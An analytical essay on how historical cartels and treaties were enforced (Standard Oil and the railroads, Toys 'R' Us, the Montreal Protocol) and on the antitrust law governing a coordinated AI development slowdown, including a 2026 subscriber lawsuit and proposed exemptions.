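In the early 1870s three railroads, the Pennsylvania, the New York Central and the Erie, carried oil from western Pennsylvania to the East Coast. According to Montague's *The Rise and Progress of the Standard Oil Company* (1904), their agents met in New York every year from 1869 to 1873 to agree on freight rates, then regularly broke the agreement to win traffic. Each year the rate from Chicago to New York for one class of freight fell from about 80 cents per hundred pounds in December to about 25 cents by late summer.

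The railroads tried to end these wars by dividing the traffic and appointing a large shipper, called an "evener", to maintain the division. They used eveners for both cattle and oil, and the oil evener was Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's refining company. Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that Standard enforced the railroads' cartel by moving its shipments from one line to another until each carried its agreed share.

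Suppose the railroads carry 100,000 barrels a month, and the Erie's share is 21,000. Standard ships 90,000 of them and independent refiners ship 10,000. If the Erie secretly cuts its rate and attracts 5,000 barrels that the independents would have sent by other lines, Standard moves 5,000 of its own barrels off the Erie. The Erie still carries 21,000 barrels but earns less on some of them. Standard doesn't need to know why the Erie gained traffic, which avoids the guesswork that can start a price war when nobody has cheated. But the method works only if the evener is large. If Standard shipped only 10,000 barrels, 2,100 of them by the Erie, it could move no more than those 2,100 and couldn't offset a gain of 5,000.

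An evener also has to know how much each railroad carries. In January 1872 the railroads signed contracts with the South Improvement Company, a group of refiners that included Rockefeller and his partners. The company promised 45% of its oil to the Pennsylvania and divided the rest equally between the other two. In return, the railroads agreed to give the company rebates, charge everyone else full rates, and send it copies of the shipping documents for all the oil they carried. Oil producers found out in February and refused to sell to the company. The railroads cancelled the contracts within a month, before the company had shipped any oil.

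A later agreement between the railroads and the main pipeline companies broke up in 1875, partly because the Erie accused the Pennsylvania of secretly favouring its ally, the Empire Transportation Company. Standard then guaranteed the Erie 27% of the oil traffic and received a 10% rebate.

Standard punished the Pennsylvania in 1877, after the Empire started to acquire refineries. This threatened Standard and the two railroads that depended on its freight. At those railroads' suggestion, Standard stopped shipping by the Pennsylvania on 18 March. The Pennsylvania responded by carrying oil at a loss, but a general strike that summer cost it millions, and in October it gave in. Standard bought the Empire's pipelines and refineries. The journalist Ida Tarbell, a fierce critic of Standard, tells the story in a chapter that The Observatory republished as *Strengthening the Foundations*. She explains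 that Standard could afford the fight because it had earned very large profits from high oil prices the winter before.

The settlement gave the Pennsylvania about 47% of the traffic, the New York Central and the Erie 21% each, and the Baltimore and Ohio 11%. The Baltimore and Ohio had refused to join earlier pools but gave in when it saw that Standard was about to acquire the pipeline that supplied most of its oil. By the end of the year Standard controlled the pipelines that fed all four railroads, so it could observe nearly all of the traffic directly.

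Standard received a 10% commission on its own freight. By early 1878 one of its pipeline companies was also collecting 20 to 35 cents on every barrel of crude oil the railroads carried, including oil shipped by Standard's competitors. These payments on other companies' shipments were called drawbacks.

The settlement lasted less than two years. The railroads stopped paying rebates in March 1879, and in June a group of oil producers opened the Tidewater pipeline, which bypassed the four railroads. The railroads cut their public rate from $1.15 a barrel to 30 cents to compete with it. Standard began to build its own pipelines to the coast, which could move oil more cheaply than trains. By 1881 Standard was guaranteeing the Pennsylvania a third of the oil traffic to the seaboard, so the railroad now depended on its former customer. A chip maker or cloud company that policed AI developers might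 also learn enough about their business to take it over.

### Other explanations of the rebates

Some economists think Standard earned its rebates by saving the railroads money. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* points out that railroads gave rebates to large shippers of many goods, and that Standard built tank cars and leased them to the railroads. One railroad claimed that a steady 60 cars of oil a day would cut the Cleveland to New York round trip from 30 days to ten, and its investment in cars from $900,000 to $300,000.

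Crane (2012), in *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*, accepts that these savings justified some of the payments. But he finds no evidence that the payments were proportional to the savings, and he thinks some of the payments may have been for running the cartel. On one line, for example, part of the drawback was a percentage of Standard's own freight rate, so it had little to do with how much the independents used Standard's warehouses.

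Standard's lawyers said it was a burden to even out the traffic among the railroads. Rockefeller testified that doing so often forced the company to ship to Philadelphia when it would have preferred New York. He meant this as a defence, but it also suggests that Standard did move its oil to suit the railroads.

Priest (2012), in *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*, disputes Granitz and Klein's account, which he calls the dominant theory. Conway (2013), in *Scholarly Debate on the South Improvement Company's Role in the Cleveland Massacre*, summarises Priest's objections. Refiners in New York, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh also belonged to the South Improvement Company scheme but did not use it to buy out their local rivals. Standard would have lost its drawbacks on the oil of any rival it bought. The railroads had little reason to want a refining monopoly,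 because a monopoly would refine less oil and so ship less.

These objections mainly concern how Standard acquired its Cleveland competitors in 1872, and the Cato Institute's point that the 1872 scheme never took effect also concerns only that year. The evidence that Standard acted as an enforcer comes more from the later agreements, especially the October 1877 letter in which Rockefeller's brother William set out the terms with the Pennsylvania Railroad. Standard probably was an enforcer, but it kept the peace among the railroads only for short periods.

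### Toys "R" Us and the toy makers

In the early 1990s, warehouse clubs such as Costco began to sell popular toys at very low prices. Toys "R" Us, then the largest American toy retailer, wanted to stop shoppers from comparing its prices with the clubs' prices. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Opinion of the Commission* (1998), the chain induced many toy makers to agree with it, and with each other, to restrict sales to the clubs. A few makers stopped selling to the clubs. Most supplied them on worse terms, for example by selling them only special packages that shoppers could not easily compare with the toys in other shops.

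Toys "R" Us had considerable power over the toy makers. It bought about 30% of the large toy companies' output, according to the appeal court's opinion in *Toys "R" Us, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Wood, 2000). But the warehouse clubs were a growing market that could make toy makers less dependent on it, and no maker wanted to leave that market to its rivals. Each wanted to know that the others would also hold back from selling to the clubs, so Toys "R" Us went from one company to the next and passed on assurances that they would. The toy makers were in much the same position as an AI developer that says it would pause if every competitor did.

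The toy makers also did much of the monitoring. According to an FTC (1998) news release, when one of them noticed a competitor's toys in a club, it complained to Toys "R" Us, which threatened to stop buying from the competitor until the competitor agreed to comply again. Toys "R" Us needed few inspectors because anyone could see what was on a club's shelves. A chip maker could rely on developers' complaints only if developers could see what their rivals were doing, and secret training runs are much harder to detect than toys on a shelf.

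The restrictions had a quick effect. Costco's toy sales grew by 51% between 1991 and 1993 but fell by 1.6% once the boycott took hold, while its total sales grew by 19.5%, according to the FTC. Mattel's sales to the clubs fell from over $23 million in 1991 to $7.5 million in 1993. Judges upheld the FTC's case in 1997 and 2000.

Swindle (1998), one of the FTC's own commissioners, doubted that the toy makers had agreed with each other, objecting that nearly all the evidence for such an agreement came from Toys "R" Us executives. *Free Riding on Hot Wheels* (2003), an article by a Columbia law professor, argues that the case suppressed an efficiency explanation, which is that clubs could profit from toys that Toys "R" Us had displayed and promoted at its own expense. If that were the whole explanation, each maker would have had its own reason to restrict the clubs, whatever its competitors did.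 The complaints about competitors' sales fit better with makers holding back only because the others did.

### How common this kind of enforcement is

*Hub and Spoke Cartels* (Clark, Horstmann and Houde, 2024) reports that in many recently prosecuted cartels, a common supplier or customer helped the firms collude. The first American case of this kind, in 1939, involved a cinema operator that coordinated film distributors to limit competition from cinemas showing films after their first run.

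Harrington's *How Do Hub-and-Spoke Cartels Operate?* examines how firms in nine European and North American cases reached an understanding, what the hub did and how well the scheme worked. *Hub-and-Spoke Cartels* (2021), his later book with Luke Garrod and Matthew Olczak, sorts these cartels into three types. A supplier may help its customers raise their prices, a customer or intermediary may help its suppliers raise theirs, or a customer may help its suppliers shut out one of its own rivals, as Toys "R" Us did. The hub already trades with every member, so it has an ordinary reason to talk to each of them and something to withhold from a member that cheats. It also usually has a stake in whether the scheme succeeds. The case studies can't show how often such schemes fail, because most known cases are ones that authorities found.

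The closest parallel to a chip maker policing AI developers is a supplier that polices its customers. In Canada's alleged bread cartel, each time bakers raised their wholesale price by seven cents a loaf, supermarkets raised their retail price by ten, so both gained. Clark and colleagues found evidence of collusion among the bakers and among the supermarkets, and estimate that it increased bread price inflation by about 40%. They call such cartels hard to explain, because a markup at each stage raises costs and reduces sales. PYMNTS's *Hub and Spoke Cartels* (2026) notes that the supplier's interests may also differ from the retailers'. The scheme ended and became public after the supermarket group Loblaw and its parent, which also owned a large baker, confessed in return for immunity.

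### The Montreal Protocol

Governments enforced a much longer restraint on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They soon agreed to phase them out completely, and rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996.

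A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter, and its rivals included ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in West Germany. The United States had only five producers, so its environmental agency could give each a quota based on past output. The quotas made CFCs scarce and therefore more profitable, and Congress introduced a tax partly to recover the windfall. The chip maker in the earlier theory could gain from a government cap in the same way.

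DuPont opposed regulation of CFCs for years. It cut back its research on substitutes around 1980 because they would have cost far more than CFCs, and few customers would have bought them while CFCs were legal. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. An American law alone would have favoured foreign producers, whereas a treaty would create a market for substitutes that DuPont was well placed to make. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of its revenue. But profit was probably not its only reason. In March 1988, days after an international scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

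AI developers have no equally obvious substitute to sell during a slowdown. They could keep selling their existing models, but a company that makes little else would lose a far larger share of its income by giving up better ones than DuPont lost by giving up CFCs.

The treaty measures each country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10 and exported 30 would report 80. Under the original text, countries would have to stop subtracting exports to non-members in 1993. If 20 of the 30 exported tonnes went to non-members, the country's consumption would be 100 tonnes, and it would have to cut more at home. In 1990 the members agreed to ban these exports.

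Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later refrigerators and other products that contained them. A country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and many of its customers, so joining became more attractive as more countries joined. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries, with two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so no government had to cut alone. Every country in the United Nations had joined by 2009.

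Developing countries with low consumption could delay each step by ten years. China and India still refused to join until 1990, when richer members agreed to create a fund to pay the extra costs of switching. The delay kept poorer countries in the treaty but left cheap CFCs on the market. After American production ended, smugglers sold new CFCs as recycled material, which was still legal to import. In Miami in the mid-1990s, customs officials ranked CFCs second only to cocaine among smuggled goods by value. Many of the smuggled CFCs came from Russia, which had failed to meet its deadline, and foreign donors eventually paid to close its CFC factories.

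In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Detection took about six years even though the emissions could be measured in the air. Researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. China tightened its enforcement, and emissions fell sharply by 2019. Air sampling worked because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, while a secret AI experiment may leave no lasting physical trace.

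### What an enforcer needs

| Case | Enforcer | Information | Punishment | Payment | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil railroads, 1875–79 | Standard Oil, their largest customer | Its own shipments and pipelines | Moving its oil to other lines | Commission, drawbacks, higher costs for rival refiners | One railroad joined; a new pipeline undercut the rest |
| Toys, 1990s | Toys "R" Us, a large customer | Complaints from rival toy makers | Refusing to buy | Less competition from the clubs | Smaller toy makers, with few famous brands |
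| CFCs, from 1989 | National governments | Company and customs records, air sampling | Fines and seizures at home, trade bans abroad | A safer ozone layer, with aid for poorer countries | Non-members lost trade, so nearly all joined |

The cases suggest that an enforcer needs to detect breaches, to be able to bear the losses from punishing them, and to benefit from doing so. The railroads' 1874 agreement with the pipeline companies broke up a year later amid suspicions of secret discounts. In 1877 Standard could afford to stop shipping by the Pennsylvania because it could use other railroads and had plenty of cash, while the Pennsylvania had neither the freight nor the money to hold out. Once Standard had its own pipelines, it had less reason to protect the railroads' rates.

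An enforcer's reason to act also determines what it enforces. Toys "R" Us policed only sales that hurt its own business. A cloud company that trained its own models could likewise police its rivals more strictly than itself. Governments had a wider interest in protecting the ozone layer, but they still had to pay some countries to take part.

A fourth condition, the enforcer's reach, matters when outsiders can supply the same market. In the 1920s Britain could restrict rubber growers in its own colonies but not those in Dutch colonies, and the scheme failed. Standard brought the Baltimore and Ohio into the pool by taking control of the pipeline that fed it, but could not do the same to Tidewater before its new pipeline opened. A chip maker that controls the best chips could put similar pressure on developers anywhere who need them, until they find another supplier.

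Three cases are too few to establish these conditions, and in all of them the enforcer succeeded for at least a while. An outside enforcer is also not always necessary, since the sugar refiners restrained themselves for eight years through their own institute. A stronger test would be a case where the enforcer clearly lacks one of the conditions, such as a supplier that can see a breach but loses money by punishing it. If the restraint held anyway, the pattern would be wrong or incomplete.

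## Court and regulatory decisions on agreements to hold back technology

The Sugar Institute and the toy makers' boycott both worked until American authorities stopped them. A slowdown that AI developers enforced well could end the same way, because competition (antitrust) law forbids many agreements between rivals even when the agreements have a good purpose.

### The per se rule and the rule of reason

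Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". A company that decides on its own to slow down does not breach it, so anyone who sues must first prove an agreement, which can be unwritten. Read literally, the ban would cover almost any contract, so judges apply it only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify using two main tests.

Under the per se rule, a court condemns an agreement without asking what justified it. The rule covers agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, because judges have seen enough of these agreements to presume they harm customers. Under the rule of reason, the court weighs harms and benefits in three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The defendants must then show that it also helped competition, for example by making a new product possible. If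 they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

The choice of legal test often decides the case. Michael Carrier, a law professor, found that plaintiffs lost at the first step in 97% of the rule-of-reason cases that American courts decided between 1999 and 2009.

A coordinated slowdown looks like a restriction of output, which suggests the per se rule would apply. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes an exception for industries that need some cooperation to offer a product at all. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a college sports association that limited how many football games its members could televise, because teams can't play each other without agreeing on rules, but the association still lost. AI developers would struggle to use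 this exception, since each can build a model without its rivals' help.

The Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes, and it shares civil enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). State attorneys general and customers can also sue. Customers can claim three times their loss, and each participant in an agreement is liable for the damage that all of them caused. If ten million subscribers pay $20 a month for AI services, and a court finds that a slowdown made each subscription worth $1 a month less, the damages come to $120 million a year, or $360 million after trebling. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the developers that took part.

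Legal risk also makes a slowdown less stable. In the running example, a developer earns 10 per period by complying. If expected legal costs cut this to 9 and its other profits stay the same, the critical discount factor rises from 0.667 to 0.75.

European law leaves more room to justify such agreements. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. When an agreement's object is to restrict competition, the authorities don't have to prove harmful effects, much as under the per se rule. But the companies can still claim an exemption if the agreement brings real improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves some competition in place.

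### Car makers that held back cleaner engines

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American car makers and their trade association for holding back equipment that reduces smog. According to the government, the companies had agreed in the 1950s to share their patents on it for free and to install it only on a date they all accepted. Under such an agreement, no company could gain much by inventing a better device first.

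The government also alleged that the companies had tried to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 model year by telling the state that an earlier date was impossible. In 1964 California approved devices from outside suppliers, which meant that cars would need them from the 1966 model year. The car makers soon announced that they could fit their own controls by then.

The companies settled within the year without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement, a court-enforced consent decree, banned them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license their existing patents on pollution-control equipment without royalties. Since there was no trial, no judge decided whether the per se rule applied.

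In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Engineers from the German car makers had met regularly between 2009 and 2014 to discuss systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid sold as AdBlue. They agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and on how far a car should be able to drive between refills. The Commission found that the companies could have cleaned exhaust beyond the legal minimum, and that the talks had assured each company that the others would not try to.

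This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development, so it reduced the fines by 20%. AI developers that agreed on a pace of development would be unlikely to get the same reduction. But the Commission accepted some of the cooperation, including a standard shape for the AdBlue filler neck and joint work on dosing software. Shared safety tests for AI would therefore have a better chance of being accepted than an agreement on the pace of development.

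Daimler also took part but avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel to the Commission. If an agreement to slow down were illegal, a developer that wanted to race could likewise report it and leave the others to face the penalties.

In both cases the restraint made the air dirtier, whereas supporters of an AI slowdown want to prevent harm. The decisions establish that rivals can break the law by agreeing to innovate more slowly, but they don't settle whether such an agreement is legal when it protects the public.

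### Capacity cuts with a public purpose

Irish beef processors had far more slaughterhouse capacity than they needed, so in 2002 the ten largest formed a society to cut it by a quarter. Some would close their plants and stay out of Irish beef processing for two years. The rest would compensate them by paying a levy of €2 for each animal up to their usual share of the slaughter and €11 for each one above it.

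Ireland's competition authority sued over the plan. The processors argued that it would rescue an industry in crisis, but in 2008 the EU's Court of Justice held that the plan's object was to restrict competition, even if it also had a legitimate aim. The judges objected to the levy partly because it discouraged the remaining processors from growing. A surcharge on computing power could help AI developers keep to a slowdown, but it would discourage growth in much the same way. The court left open whether the plan could qualify for an exemption, and the processors eventually dropped their claim to one.

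In 2013, the Dutch competition authority weighed the public benefits of a plan by power companies to close five coal plants from the 1980s, which had about a tenth of the country's generating capacity. The plan was part of a national energy agreement. The authority estimated that higher electricity prices would cost consumers about €75 million a year, and that cleaner air would be worth about €30 million a year. It gave no credit for lower carbon emissions, because other companies could have used the plants' emission permits under the EU's trading system. It concluded that the joint closure would probably break competition law.

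In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission let washing machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers.

An AI slowdown would be much harder to value. A slowdown that cost consumers €10 billion would pass a simple version of the Dutch calculation if it lowered the chance of a €10 trillion disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a change, so the result would depend on whose estimate the authority believed.

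### The Supreme Court's answer to a safety defence

American companies may not be able to defend an agreement to slow AI development by arguing that it protects the public. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, so defendants could not argue that competition itself was harmful.

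Felstead thinks a court might treat a pause in AI more leniently than the engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The possible harm is catastrophic, and most of the people it would hurt are not customers of AI companies. A pause that starts only after a failed safety test is also narrower than a general ban on bidding. But the engineers lost even though unsafe buildings would also have endangered people who were not their customers. For the argument to succeed, the Supreme Court would probably have to limit its own precedent, and until it does, a developer's lawyers would have good reason to advise against joining a pause.

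### Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme

The legal risk depends heavily on how a pause works. Under the scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, when one model fails a test for a dangerous capability, every developer pauses work on similar models. The developers also hold back related research, and they resume only after studying the capability and adding precautions.

The scheme has four versions, and Felstead assessed each of them under American law:

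| Version | What binds developers | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with each other | High, probably under the per se rule |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with the same auditor | Intermediate |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None for required pauses |

A voluntary pause is legally safe only if each developer decides alone. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court refused to infer an agreement merely because regional telephone companies had all stayed out of one another's territories. Likewise, a developer could choose to pause after seeing a rival do so, but if the two had exchanged promises beforehand, a court could find that they had an agreement.

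Felstead sees a plausible argument for applying the rule of reason to the mutual auditor. The auditor would be independent and its tests objective, so it might resemble a technical standards-setting organisation, which Congress has protected from the per se rule. However, the contracts would still act as a joint limit on output, and developers would sign them knowing that their rivals were signing similar ones.

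In its charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to human-level AI before it does, and to start assisting that project. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing. Felstead points out that assisting the project would presumably need the other company's consent, which could turn the assistance into an agreement.

As Felstead warns, the terms that make a pause enforceable also help a plaintiff prove an agreement existed. A vague understanding would be harder to prove, but it would probably not slow developers down, since vague messages did not raise prices in the laboratory experiments.

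In 1941 the US Supreme Court upheld an FTC order against the Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of dress designers that had tried in the 1930s to stop shops from selling copies of its members' designs. The Guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, audited its members' books, ran its own tribunals and fined members that sold to banned shops. Fabric makers also joined, and supplied dressmakers on the condition that they didn't make copies. The Court counted the private tribunals against the scheme and gave no weight to the designers' argument that they were protecting themselves from theft.

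### When a supplier refuses to sell

A chip maker can avoid much of this problem if it acts alone. Colgate, a soap company, told its dealers what prices to charge and stopped supplying those that charged less. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a seller may choose its customers and announce in advance when it will refuse to sell, if it isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly. By this reasoning, a chip maker could announce that it won't supply any developer that exceeds a training limit, then cut off those that do.

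The chip maker would lose this protection if it also organised its customers. The drug company Parke, Davis wanted pharmacies to stop selling its products at a discount. It got wholesalers to cut off pharmacies that disobeyed, and it won over other pharmacies by telling them that one was willing to stop advertising discounts. In 1960 the Supreme Court ruled that this went beyond a simple refusal to sell. Toys "R" Us later did much the same when it passed assurances from one toy maker to another.

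In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer does not necessarily join a conspiracy when it drops a dealer after other dealers complain. The plaintiff also needs evidence that the manufacturer did not decide independently. Developers could therefore report a rival's suspected training run to a chip maker, as long as the chip maker decided independently whether to keep supplying the rival.

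The law thus discourages some of the methods that work best in theory and in laboratory experiments. Suppliers in the experiments reduced sales most when they talked openly with all their customers at once, but a plaintiff could argue that the customers reached an agreement at such a meeting. Separate contracts between a supplier and each developer are legally safer, because American courts usually judge restrictions between a seller and a buyer under the rule of reason. However, the supplier can more easily undercut separate contracts in secret, unless it publishes them.

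An agreement among several suppliers to stop serving a developer would be a group boycott. The Supreme Court has treated boycotts most harshly mainly when the companies involved dominate a market or control something a rival needs. Makers of advanced chips or the largest cloud companies could easily meet that description.

A single dominant supplier can act without an agreement with competitors, so it is in a better legal position than suppliers that act together, but it is still barred from obtaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means. That ban is a particular problem for a supplier that trains its own models, because cutting off a developer would also remove a competitor. Such a supplier might still win in court, since American courts in recent decades have been reluctant to force companies to deal with their rivals. Antitrust law therefore poses the fewest problems for a dominant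 chip maker that owns no developer and enforces its own published rule.

### The lawsuit of September 2026

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*, described in Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs, who hope to represent other subscribers too, claim that the companies broke Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their models more slowly. They want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

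These plaintiffs rely mainly on public statements, whereas cartel plaintiffs usually have to uncover secret meetings. They allege that Amodei published his call to slow down on September 12, and that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. They also point to a statement that executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in July, and to a working group that has allegedly met regularly since then.

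A 1939 Supreme Court decision may help the plaintiffs. A cinema operator had sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked each to impose restrictions on rival cinemas. The court inferred an agreement among the distributors without proof that they had spoken to one another, because each knew that the plan needed the others' cooperation and went along with it. The plaintiffs could argue that Amodei's essay was a similar invitation and that endorsing it amounted to accepting the invitation.

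The distributors, however, had changed their contracts, whereas an executive who agrees that the industry should slow down hasn't necessarily promised to slow his own company. According to the plaintiffs, Altman went further by committing OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan. The companies could reply that each had its own reasons to want more safety work, as the telephone companies in *Twombly* had their own reasons to stay out of each other's territories. They could also argue that part of the evidence is lobbying. The July statement asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, and since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected companies that campaign together for government action.

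Damages are another weakness in the plaintiffs' case. Subscription prices did not rise, so they claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that subscribers pay the same for a product that improves more slowly than it would under competition. They would have to show how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement. They concede that the effect had not yet reached the products, because models take months to develop.

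The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The defendants' responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the first case conference is set for December 23.

### The request for an exemption

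In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" that would let developers hold certain safety conversations. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or for legislation to begin. The two positions are compatible if each company can take the first steps alone, but not if those steps require a shared limit.

Three days after the essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was speaking for himself and did not name Anthropic. He reasoned that regulation would keep new competitors out, and an exemption would then let the established companies cooperate without facing that new competition (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

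Other officials have been just as hostile. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies approached both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, a request the administration called "moat-digging". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate free of antitrust law. Some of his colleagues were more open to an exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year.

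Critics outside the government also distrust the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, but they propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Joint safety work is much easier to defend than a joint slowdown, and some of the disagreement arises because people call both "coordination".

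The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether developers that slow the release of new capabilities for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case and argued that officials should not weigh safety against competition at all. The report prints only a few answers in full, all anonymous, so the panel is weak evidence of what antitrust lawyers in general think.

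New antitrust guidance is more likely than an exemption. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner but not yet chair, voted against the withdrawal (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into such collaboration, and several commenters asked for protection for AI safety work. The Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance in November.

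A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. A letter would help developers find out where the limits are, but neither a letter nor new guidelines would bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so the subscribers could have sued anyway.

Congress has offered stronger protection in other fields, and Felstead suggests two models. One is a law on joint research, which guarantees the rule of reason to the companies it covers and limits plaintiffs to recovering their actual losses. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover a pause, perhaps allowing one only for a limited time after a specific danger appears. The other is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange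 information about cyber threats. A similar law for AI would let developers warn each other about a dangerous capability, but it would not by itself let them agree to stop work.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a third possibility. Companies that follow a voluntary agreement under the act have a defence against antitrust suits if the government has approved and supervises the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. Using the act for a slowdown would be unusual, because it is meant to secure supplies, and would need the administration's support.

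### A slowdown required by law

A legal duty to slow down removes the antitrust problem. The Dutch competition authority objected to an agreement among power companies to close five old coal plants, since the companies could not lawfully agree to make consumers pay for cleaner air. The government could impose that cost, and it set efficiency standards that the plants could not meet. All five had shut by July 2017.

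A statute shields competitors from competition law only for the conduct it requires. If a law made every developer wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, and the developers privately agreed to wait 90, their agreement on the extra 30 days would be treated like any other agreement between competitors. The German car makers broke competition law in a similar way, by agreeing on how they would behave beyond a legal minimum.

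Opponents of an exemption may still support regulation. In September, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed the leaders of Congress for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By then, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

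In early December, three major proposals for regulating frontier AI were before members of Congress, and none had become law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they would affect the pace of development differently:

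- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A developer could probably still use an unapproved model internally, so this might delay products more than research.
- The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and would place its evaluators inside AI companies. It comes closest to the slowdown that Amodei asked for, but it is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

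In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would go much further by pausing advanced AI development altogether (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, Reason magazine, November 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

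## Measurements of concentration and ownership in the AI supply chain

If Congress gave a regulator the power to limit the pace of AI, the regulator would need companies that could enforce the limit. The best candidates are suppliers that developers can't quickly replace. Market share is only a rough guide to which suppliers these are. A supplier with 90% of a market has little power if its customers can switch within weeks, and one with 20% can have a lot of power if every other supplier is sold out.

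### Market shares and substitutes

Most of the shares below come from *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its mostly wealthy member countries on economic policy. The replacement times are rough estimates based on construction times, product cycles and contract terms.

| Layer | Main firms and share | Nearest substitute | Time to replace |
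|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, over 80% of advanced tools and all extreme ultraviolet machines (2025) | Nikon and Canon, for less precise machines only | Many years |
| Fabrication | TSMC, about 90% of the most advanced chips (2024) | Samsung, Intel | Years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, over 50%; Samsung and Micron make the rest (2025) | The other two makers | Years when all three have sold out |
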